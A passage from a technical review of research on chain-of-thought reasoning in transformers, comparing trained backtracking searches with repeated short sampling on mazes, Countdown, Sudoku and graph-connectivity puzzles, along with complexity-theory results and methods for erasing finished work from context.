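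It is also unclear why swapped traces help. With a smaller training set, Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy dipped when they swapped only some traces, but recovered when they swapped all of them. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same group, suggests that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the pattern means. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace acts as an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely even if the trace makes no sense to a reader. The results are also consistent with the model using the extra forward passes to work on the maze internally while it writes unrelated text.

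### When the content of the trace matters

In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A\* traces written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
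| Cave-like | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

They consider this largely consistent with their results on small models, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen3-8B. But training on plans alone did at least as well on these mazes, so the swapped traces added no benefit. Training on correct traces helped greatly with long corridors, but it did worse than training on plans alone for the cave-like mazes.

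*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that also involved Kambhampati, found a similar limit in artificial school word problems. The problem generator records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check every step. The researchers trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
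|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model trained on swapped traces had learned almost nothing that carried over to longer problems. It also did worse than the model without traces on problems of the training length. The scrambled traces were never valid but still helped, probably because they contained the right names and numbers for the problem and ended in readable steps. So a trace can be useful without being a correct derivation, but its connection to the problem mattered a great deal here.

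Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. More than half of these invalid traces had no visible error in form or arithmetic, so finding the mistake required comparing the trace with the problem.

These word problems contain irrelevant quantities but no dead ends, so they test whether a model chooses the right steps, not whether it backtracks. The model trained on correct traces almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of planning, but Puduppully and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The training questions always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could avoid unnecessary steps just by working towards that quantity. When they asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the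 share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question asked for.

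## Countdown and Sudoku: backtracking against repeated sampling

In Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, the search-trained model had the advantage of more attempts per puzzle. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. Their backtracking model, trained on depth-first searches, uses it for one long chain of thought. Their direct model, trained only on correct solutions, generates many short, independent answers and is counted as solving a puzzle if any of them is right.

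### What a long chain costs

The researchers measured the budget in arithmetic operations. Some of the work is the same for every token. The rest comes from attention, in which the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the thousandth token needs about ten times as many comparisons as the hundredth. For $N$ chains of $T$ tokens each, in a network with $L$ layers, the total cost is

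$$C = N L\left(aT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the fixed cost per token in each layer and $d$ is the length of the network's internal vectors. Because of the second term, one chain of 4,000 tokens takes about 8 million comparisons per layer, while ten chains of 400 tokens take only 0.8 million between them.

In the small networks of this study, most of the compute still goes to operations whose compute per token doesn't depend on the chain's length. With the dimensions of the 17-million-parameter model, a chain of 4,096 tokens takes as much compute as about 11 chains of 512 tokens, compared with 8 if compute grew only in proportion to length. The growth in attention compute therefore puts the backtracking model at a moderate disadvantage.

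### The two games

In Countdown, a player with $n$ numbers left can choose any pair and any of four operations, which gives $4\binom{n}{2}$ moves. Starting with four numbers, there are 24 first moves, 12 second moves and 4 third moves, or 1,152 complete paths. (The figure of 3,888 for the Game of 24 is higher because it counts subtraction and division in both orders.)

One of the printed puzzles has the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. The depth-first search starts with 96 − 78 = 18. It then reaches four wrong results (7, 29, 15 and 29 again) before it finds 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. The backtracking model trains on all of this text, and the direct model only on the three correct steps. The search program discards states whose numbers have a sum too far from the target. This keeps searches short but sometimes removes the only route to a solution, and the program solves 57%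 of puzzles.

In Sudoku, a player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The researchers used hard puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells given. Their search program fills in cells that allow only one digit and guesses when no such cells are left. In a printed example, it makes three guesses and fills in more than 30 further cells before it finds a cell that no digit fits. It changes the third guess, fails again, and then goes back to the second guess, which was the mistake.

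Qin and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown puzzles or about 3 million Sudoku puzzles. They tested each model on 200 new puzzles and gave no credit for a partly correct grid.

### A split result

The direct model solved more Countdown puzzles at every budget. On Sudoku the backtracking model did better, although its lead shrank as the budget grew.

The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 3, 17, 38 and 144 million parameters. In Countdown, only the direct models improved with size, so the gap widened. In Sudoku, both kinds improved and the backtracking model stayed ahead. With 200 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the consistent pattern across sizes and budgets is better evidence than any single difference in scores.

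### Why backtracking lost on Countdown

The backtracking model had learned a mediocre way to search. It reached many more wrong final results per puzzle before a correct one than the direct model did. After later reinforcement learning, the puzzles the backtracking model solved overlapped less with those that depth-first search solved, which suggests that the original model had been following its training searches closely. The direct model had never seen a search order, so it could learn which first moves tend to work.

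This also explains why larger backtracking models did no better. At the largest budget, the 17-million-parameter model solved 51% of the 200 puzzles, already close to the search program's 57%. A larger model can copy the program's searches more exactly, but that doesn't improve them. In Sudoku, the search program solved 97% of the test puzzles, far more than any of the models, so larger models still had room to improve.

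Training on a mixture of depth-first and breadth-first searches helped. Either method would find every solution if it could search the whole tree, but *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that with pruning and a limited budget, each solves some Countdown puzzles that the other misses. Qin and colleagues found no single best strategy among those they compared. Keeping fewer states in a breadth-first search shortens the traces but causes it to miss more solutions.

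The written searches were also longer than necessary, because the model writes out every state, operation and result, even when it could work out the result without writing anything. The researchers therefore trained another version on traces with one step left out, so that the model had to do that step in its forward pass. This version solved 124 puzzles, or 62%. Their table shows that it solved 41 puzzles the original model had missed and missed 19 the original had solved, which contradicts their statement that it solved all the puzzles the original had. The improvement is still larger than chance would easily produce.

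Even with these changes, the backtracking models did not overtake the direct model at larger budgets. Poor strategy and wordiness account for part of the gap, but the experiments do not explain the rest.

### Why backtracking won on Sudoku

Qin and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the depth of the search tree. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, whereas a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. To test this, they made a deeper version of Countdown and a shallower version of Sudoku.

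Adding numbers to Countdown would make the search tree much wider as well as deeper, since a fifth number alone raises the number of paths to 46,080. The researchers therefore stacked two puzzles instead. In one example, the player must first make 31 from 22, 77, 24 and 48, and then make 96 from 31, 12, 36 and 35. On these stacked puzzles, the direct model's lead shrank, and in some cases it fell behind.

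The shallower Sudoku puzzles started with about ten more cells filled in. With 38 million parameters, the backtracking model's lead narrowed at every budget, but the results with 17 million were inconclusive.

Stacking changes more than depth, however, because it adds a point at which the solver can confirm that the first half is right. Suppose the direct model gets each half right 40% of the time. It then gets both right in 16% of its answers, and when only the second half is wrong, it throws away a correct first half. A backtracking model that has made 31 can keep it and search only the second half. It tries at most 1,152 paths in each half, or 2,304 in total, whereas there are about 1.3 million combinations of the two. Sudoku allows something similar, since the cells filled in before the first wrong guess stay correct. Backtracking may therefore do better on these puzzles because it preserves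 partial progress, which is possible in many but not all deep problems.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the amount of backtracking in the training data. They fine-tuned small pretrained models on traces that each contained a fixed number of wrong turns and returns, then applied reinforcement learning. The models got one answer per puzzle:

| Game | Backtracks per training trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
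|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

On an easier task, finding the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, traces without backtracking worked best. So the most useful amount of backtracking rose with difficulty, which fits the explanation based on depth. The exact numbers for Sudoku are less certain, because Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with one and with ten. That pattern looks more like unstable training than a real optimum at five.

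Other studies have had good results from teaching models to search Sudoku grids in writing. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 66% of hard 4×4 puzzles after training that included failed paths, compared with 48% after training on correct paths alone. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), a small GPT-2-style transformer reached 99% accuracy by combining simple Sudoku rules with a written depth-first search that minimized guesses. Neither study compared its models with repeated sampling at equal compute, but the second shows that a written search can be very accurate when it imitates a good search procedure.

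### What reinforcement learning changed

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the same puzzles using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each puzzle, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

With 4,096 tokens per answer, the backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the searches it had originally learned from. The puzzles it solved also overlapped less with those that depth-first search solved, so it had apparently moved away from that strategy. But the direct model had already reached about the same accuracy through repeated sampling, before any reinforcement learning.

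The direct model's first-attempt accuracy rose sharply, to about 42%. (The paper gives both 42.5% and 82 of 200 puzzles, which would be 41%.) Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 82 of these puzzles within 64 attempts. The training thus seems to have turned correct answers that the model gave occasionally into its first answers. Its answers also became less varied, and drawing more of them no longer helped much.

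In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped written search much less. They trained a model with 228 million parameters on Countdown searches that mixed depth-first and breadth-first steps, also with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points, to 60.0%.

They also trained a model that can divide its search among child threads. At any point, it can start several threads, give each a different part of the problem, and continue once they return their results. Only successful paths go into the parent's text, so dead ends don't use up its context. Reinforcement learning raised this model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, and the average number of threads it started rose from 6.1 to 8.2. When the researchers made it use ten threads, its accuracy was almost the same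 before this training (83.2%) as after it (83.3%), so the improvement came from searching more rather than from choosing better steps.

Qin and colleagues' backtracking model may have improved partly in the same way. Many failed searches in its training data were short, because the program had discarded the right path early and then stopped. A model that learned to continue in such cases would solve more puzzles even if its individual choices were no better.

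The study by Pan and colleagues also tested repeated sampling from a model that already writes out its search. At least one of eight independent searches succeeded on 68.4% of puzzles, only about 11 percentage points more than a single search. The model with child threads solved 80.1% using fewer total tokens. Its threads can divide up much of the work that independent searches would duplicate.

### Reconciling the two Countdown results

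Gandhi and colleagues' search-trained model solved about twice as many puzzles as their model trained on correct steps, which solved 25.73%. Qin and colleagues found that the direct model did better on the same kind of puzzle, because they allowed it more than one attempt. If a model has a 25.73% chance on every puzzle, three independent attempts give it a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller, since a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the same easy puzzles. But one long search takes as much compute as 11 or more short answers, so the direct model can make many more than three attempts to catch up.

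Both findings can therefore be true, because training on searches produces a better single answer, while training on correct paths produces a better set of answers for the same compute, at least when the puzzles are shallow.

The second finding also depends on having a perfect checker. Qin and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the direct model's answers was correct. When they instead took its most frequent answer, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt, partly because a Countdown puzzle often has several solutions, which split the vote. The backtracking model relies less on an outside checker because it compares each result with the target as it searches, and those comparisons count toward its budget.

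Many other kinds of answer are much harder to check than a Countdown solution. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a limit for sampling with an imperfect checker. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are correct, $T$ the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and $F$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many answers the model writes, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is at most

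$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

For Countdown, $F$ is zero and the limit is 100%. With $p=0.4$, $T=0.9$ and $F=0.47$, the limit is 56%. Running the checker several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the limit. In the paper's example, 60% of the wrong answers each pass the checker more than half the time, so they pass a majority vote more often than a single check, and the limit falls to 50%.

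*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observed this problem in programming tasks checked by human-written tests. The model solved easy tasks within a few attempts. On harder tasks, additional attempts were more likely to produce faulty code that passed the tests. Once the researchers penalized such code, further sampling soon did more harm than good.

### Repeated attempts by larger models

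*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice in pretrained reasoning models. A model can answer the same question several times independently, or in sequence, given one or all of its earlier answers each time. Answering in sequence differs from backtracking inside one chain because the model completes an answer before it reconsiders. The comparison matched the number of answers, not the compute.

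Independent answers did better on competition mathematics and programming for models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. The difference remained when a perfect checker picked the best answer from each set, so the selection method did not cause it. Longer inputs did not explain it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was about 61% to 63% with up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code placed before a programming problem, and 62% without the added code.

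The models explored less once they had seen an earlier answer. They wrote shorter chains of thought and often produced nearly the same solution again. For example, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh and eighth answers to a problem whose correct answer is 735, with almost identical reasoning. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), no earlier study had shown that models without special training give better answers when they generate them in sequence than when they generate them independently.

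A single thread doesn't have to repeat itself. *Failing to Explore* (2026) proves for two search tasks that one thread with a budget of $N$ steps can visit everything that $p$ parallel threads visit with $N/p$ steps each. The proof counts only steps and ignores the extra computation that attention needs as a thread grows longer. Apart from that computation, if a single thread does worse than parallel threads on these tasks, the cause is the model's choice of steps and not the sequential format.

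*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total number of tokens, using six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting the budget helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions that the models answered purely in text. It helped least on tasks such as repairing software, where the models worked in a computer environment that kept its state. One likely reason is that a long attempt can build on its earlier files and test results, while a fresh attempt has to produce them again.

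## Connectivity puzzles: one long chain against many short ones

On Countdown, Sudoku and competition mathematics, whether one long chain beat many short ones depended on the task and on how well the model searched. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory they require, have proved that certain puzzles need a long chain, however many short ones a model writes. The proofs describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. They don't establish whether training finds those weights or whether generating a chain of the required length is practical.

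### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may have any number of inputs. As the circuit's input gets longer, the number of gates may grow as a polynomial in its length, such as the square or cube, but the depth, or number of layers, must stay the same, so the circuit can perform many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

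*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs translate each part of the network into gates. Attention needs majority gates because it averages over many tokens. The proofs allow the network's numbers to have about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

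Most theorists believe that deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved it, and TC0 could still turn out to contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. If they are right, the obstacle for transformers is their fixed depth rather than the rest of their design. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can decide connectivity if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. So few layers can be enough because each layer can double the reach of a search, as in Saparov and colleagues' models.

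### What a written chain adds

A model that writes out its steps can pass through the same layers any number of times. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute, for chains of different lengths. The table combines their results with a tighter limit for very short chains, taken from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

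| Written steps for an input of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute in one reading |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

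For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. The machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. Each token of the chain records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To take the next step, the network needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the recorded moves to find that position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

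The lookup requires the position $x$, but attention produces averages instead of sums, so at step $i$ the network has only $x/i$. The same position is therefore represented by different values at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by using the pair $(x/i,\ 1/i)$, which is the vector $(x, 1)$ divided by $i$ and so points in the same direction at every step. Once the network rescales all such vectors to the same length, two of them match only if they represent the same position.

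Their construction uses idealised attention and a slightly generalised form of the usual rescaling. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain can grow without limit.

A transformer with suitable weights can carry out depth-first search in a single chain, including every return from a dead end. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out systematic backtracking, although it was harder to train small transformers to do this on larger graphs. But a long search still needs a long chain. Each forward pass takes polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length amounts to a polynomial-time algorithm. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that no chain of polynomial length can therefore solve an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, which few theorists expect.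 If a solver has to try every setting of 50 yes-or-no variables, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and writing them out takes at least as many tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes, but does not prove, that a network with too few layers can't track a deep search tree, even if its layers are made wider. This limit need not hold when the chain records every move, because the network can then look up its place in the tree. Ma and Sojoudi's proof for written depth-first search, for example, needs only two layers.

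### How long the chain has to be

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of about $n^2$ steps is enough to decide whether one node can reach another in a graph of $n$ nodes, but a better method might need a much shorter chain. Tomlinson and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of a transformer, the number of tokens must be at least proportional to the number of edges. In their model, the text can be cut at any point, and when the network produces a token, the only information it has about the part before the cut is a summary of a few bits and the contents of a few tokens. They then construct pairs of graphs that have different answers but give the network the same information at every step of a short chain.

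A short chain of thought is enough to follow some long paths. If every node has a single outgoing edge, following $k$ edges takes $k$ tokens, however large the rest of the graph is.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a similar minimum chain length for transformers whose attention selects one token at a time. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the argument that connectivity lies outside TC0. For a graph with $E$ edges and $V$ nodes, the minimum is proportional to $E\log V$. Small transformers trained with chains of about this length answered every question correctly on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes.

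Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on graphs of up to 101 nodes. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to graph size. They then turned off its hidden reasoning and told it to reason visibly in a fixed number of words. With 50 or 100 words, it did worse on larger graphs, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at 101 nodes, so its ordinary reasoning was longer than necessary.

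### Two targets and a vote

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) used connectivity to compare one long chain with many short ones. A model receives a shuffled list of edges, a start node $s$ and two targets, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and must identify which target is connected to $s$. The graph has two separate, identical parts, one containing $s$ and one target, and the other containing the second target. Guessing is right half the time, and a path from $s$ to the correct target proves the answer.

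Assuming that connectivity lies outside TC0, the first theorem shows that a single chain of polynomial length can solve every such puzzle, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length can't do noticeably better than guessing on all of them. The short chains are limited because each forward pass is equivalent to a TC0 circuit, and a constant number of these circuits in a row still has constant depth. The vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

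This covers only chains whose length doesn't grow with the graph. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simpler model of reasoning, the vertex query model, in which a solver can learn about the graph only by naming a node and receiving a list of its neighbours. They assume that the number of queries a chain can make is at most proportional to its length.

Suppose the graph consists of two separate paths of $L$ nodes each, and $s$ is at one end of a path. A solver can walk from $s$ to the other end with $L-1$ queries, which is 99 for paths of 100 nodes. With $(L-2)/2$ queries or fewer, or 49 in the same example, its chance of being right is exactly one half. After so few queries, there is always a place along the paths where the solver has looked at neither one. Swapping the rest of the two paths from that place onward would reverse the answer without changing anything the solver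 has seen.

### The bridge graph

In the two-path puzzle, the failing chains are too short to reach the target. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore designed the bridge graph, on which chains can fail even when they are longer than the shortest path. A bridge graph is a row of $d$ segments. Each segment has two routes to the next intersection, one of $l$ steps and one of $2l$, so the shortest path takes $ld$ steps. The theorem uses a restricted version of the query model in which the solver starts at $s$ and can name only nodes that an earlier query returned.

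At an intersection, the routes look the same, and the solver can't tell them apart until it has followed one for $l$ steps. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the theorem gives two limits:

- With $(1+\delta)\,2ld$ queries, a solver can succeed with probability at least $1-e^{-d\delta^2/2}$.
- With at most $(1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{2}ld$ queries, no solver can succeed with probability above $\tfrac12+e^{-3d\delta^2/4}$.

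With 100 segments and $\delta=0.3$, the shortest path is $100l$ steps long. A solver with $260l$ queries succeeds at least 98.9% of the time, since $e^{-4.5}$ is about 0.011. A solver with $105l$ queries could follow the shortest path if given the route. Without the route, its probability of success exceeds 1/2 by at most $e^{-6.75}$, or about 0.001.

The successful solver explores one route for $l$ steps and tries another if it hasn't reached the next intersection. It may start on the short route, the long route or an unused route leading back, so a segment takes $l$, $2l$ or $3l$ queries. The average for the whole graph is $200l$ queries, and the remaining $60l$ allow for unlucky choices of route.

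A majority vote amplifies whatever advantage the individual chains have over guessing. If each chain had the largest advantage that the theorem allows, the vote would need about 34,000 chains of $105l$ queries each to reach two-thirds accuracy. Together they would make nearly 14,000 times as many queries as the single long chain. With a perfect checker, only one chain would have to reach the target, but that would still take about 850 chains on average.

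Even these figures overstate how well short chains do. To finish within $105l$ queries, a solver has to pick the short route in at least 95 of the 100 segments, which at even odds happens about six times in $10^{23}$ attempts. Short chains fail because they share no progress. If one gets through 60 segments before running out of queries, the next still starts from $s$. Countdown puzzles with four numbers take only three steps, so there was much less progress to lose, and short independent answers did better.

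Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons for their query model but no proof that transformers obey it. Some models can look several steps ahead without writing anything, as GPT-5.4 did when it solved path-star graphs with seven-step paths. One token may therefore replace several queries, which would shorten the chain needed. But if the routes are longer than the model can look ahead, it still has to guess at each intersection. The theorem also guarantees neither success nor failure between $150l$ and $200l$ queries in this example.

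### Tests on small and large models

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with routes of 3 and 5 steps, plus dead ends of 3 steps. They used three kinds of training chains and gave each model the same total number of training tokens. They counted a chain as valid if it started at $s$, reached a target and contained only nodes adjacent to earlier ones.

| Training chains | Valid chains on graphs of depth 5 |
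|---|---|
| The shortest path | 0.0% |
| A path found by depth-first search, without the dead ends | 11.2% |
| Every node the search visited, in order | 100% |

The model trained on shortest paths couldn't identify the short branch, and it hadn't learned how to continue after taking a wrong one. Its success rate matched the probability that a depth-first search choosing branches at random follows the shortest path, which is $1/(3\times4^{d-1})$ at depth $d$, or 1 in 768 at depth 5. At that rate, it would need about 2,300 chains for a 95% chance of finding a valid one, while the model trained on full searches needs one.

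Chains could be useful for training even when they came from an inefficient search. In another test, the researchers used random walks that reached the target within a set number of steps, and accuracy rose as they allowed longer walks. A two-layer model failed on deeper graphs when its training chains listed only newly visited nodes, but it succeeded when they also included each step back to an earlier node, which left less to compute in the forward pass.

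The model trained on full searches always did better with one longer chain than with several shorter ones totaling the same number of tokens. Attention takes more compute in longer chains, so the advantage would be smaller if compute were held equal instead.

The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on bridge graphs with two segments. They cut off each chain at regular intervals up to 4,096 tokens, forced the model to answer, and took majority votes over as many as 64 chains. The models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do clearly better than guessing, and voting hardly helped until chains reached that length. However, the models spent many of those tokens describing their general approach before starting on the graph. GPT-5.2 succeeded on other connectivity puzzles with 200 words, which suggests that more concise models would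 need much shorter chains.

Training on its own successes can teach a model to write longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the model trained on paths without dead ends and had it attempt 500,000 puzzles. They kept the chains that passed the check, regardless of length, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. After four rounds on graphs of depth 3, the share of valid chains had risen from 21.2% to 92.0%, and the average valid chain was longer. The original model had occasionally recovered from a wrong branch, although its training data contained no such recoveries. Chains with recoveries were longer than the rest, and training on them made recovery more common, which raised the average length.

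Longer chains don't help on every problem. Nadgir and colleagues calculate the best number of steps for chains that only divide one decision into smaller ones. In their theory, the error of a choice among $m$ options is proportional to $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ now stands for the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. The best number of options per step is $e^{d/2}$, or about 20 when $d$ is 6. With 8,000 possible answers, the total error in relative units is 20 for a single choice, 8.1 for three steps and 9.9 for six. This calculation leaves out backtracking, so it doesn't apply to the bridge graph, where a long chain helps because it can recover from wrong turns.

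### Erasing dead ends

When a chain of thought backtracks, every abandoned branch stays in the context and adds to the computation needed for each later token. Complexity theorists treat time and memory as separate resources. A depth-first search uses far less memory than time, but an ordinary chain of thought needs memory in proportion to its number of steps.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to discard finished work. The model writes a special token to open a subproblem, another to separate its working from the result, and a third to close the subproblem. A program then deletes the working and the three tokens, leaving only the result. In the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, the model could open a subproblem for 2×5, try 10+3, 10−3 and 10×3, and close it with "2×5 fails", the only part of the subproblem that would remain in the context. Subproblems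 can contain further subproblems, so the program can erase a large branch piece by piece.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of puzzle. SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula. QBF adds conditions of the form "for every value of this variable", which makes it resemble a game against an opponent. In Einstein's puzzle, the solver uses clues about the colours, owners and pets of five houses to work out who owns the fish. The models had 11 million parameters for SAT and QBF and 25 million for Einstein's puzzle.

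| Puzzle | Longest context, in tokens: plain chain | With erasing | Accuracy: plain chain | With erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

The paper's text gives 61% instead of 73% for plain chains on QBF. A model that answered without a chain scored 51% on SAT and 66% on QBF, so plain chains were barely better than no chain on the largest formulas.

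Both kinds of model had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off anything longer. Only about 1% of the plain chain for a large QBF formula fit in that window, so the plain model's failure is weak evidence of how well it could reason with enough room. In a fairer comparison, on formulas with three to six variables and no limit on length, both methods could learn the task, but the model that erased its work needed less computation to learn it.

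Erasing shortens the context, but the model still has to generate all the intermediate steps. This takes about 150,000 tokens for the largest QBF formulas, and that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each token takes less computation, however, because attention compares it with at most 649 others, which reduces the number of comparisons more than a hundredfold.

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with this method can simulate any Turing machine that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells of tape, writing a number of tokens proportional to $T$ and keeping a context whose length is proportional to $S$. The model replaces its text with a summary once the text is about twice as long as the summary would be. If it summarised after every token, the context would stay just as short, but the model would write about $S$ times as many tokens in total.

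With a context of polynomial length, such a model can solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory, including QBF. A plain chain of polynomial length can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is a smaller class. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for ordinary attention and low-precision numbers. For a computation of $t$ steps that uses $s$ cells on an input of $w$ symbols, its construction keeps the context within $8(s+3)$ tokens and the whole text within $8t+4+2w$. The network has to be built for a chosen maximum of $s$.

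### What erasing costs

A search that discards its results may have to compute them again. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) studies this with the knapsack problem, where a solver picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Different early choices often leave the same remaining items and capacity. A PENCIL model solves this subproblem from scratch every time, so its search can grow exponentially long even when the number of distinct subproblems is modest.

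Sung and colleagues added an external memory that the model can write results to and read from. With seven or more items, this took fewer tokens than PENCIL alone, and the advantage grew with each further item. On a shortest-path algorithm that never repeats a subproblem, the memory doubled the number of tokens. A plain chain keeps all its working, but Sung and colleagues point out that a model that reaches a wrong conclusion and erases its working can't go back to find the mistake.

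The theorems on summarising also assume that the context can grow with the problem, whereas a real model has a fixed window. A May 2026 essay on Turing-completeness, also titled *Position*, considers a model whose window and numerical precision are both fixed. However often such a model summarises its text, it can do no more than a machine with a constant amount of memory. It needs storage outside the window to do more.

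In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) use a model that can call itself on a subproblem in a fresh context. A program stores the unfinished parent context outside the window and restores it when the call returns an answer. PENCIL also handles nested subproblems, but it keeps all the unfinished ones in a single context.

Summarising is provably as good as any other way of managing a single context of length $S$, and it handles problems that need memory proportional to $S$. With unlimited nested calls, a model whose active context is proportional to $S$ can do any computation of up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps, which covers everything summarising can do and probably more. In experiments, a small model trained on game trees for Go on a 4×4 board did better with nested calls than with a plain chain or a single managed context.

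The computation may still take exponentially many steps, and the stack of stored contexts may become exponentially deep. Unless earlier results are saved, nested calls also repeat work, as PENCIL does. Each call's context must also fit the part of the original problem that the call needs to read.

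## Reasoning models: backtracking learned by reinforcement

Most of the small models that wrote out their searches had learned from example searches generated by a program. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, had no such examples. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering correctly and following a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model came to write much longer chains of thought, in which it went back to earlier steps and questioned them.

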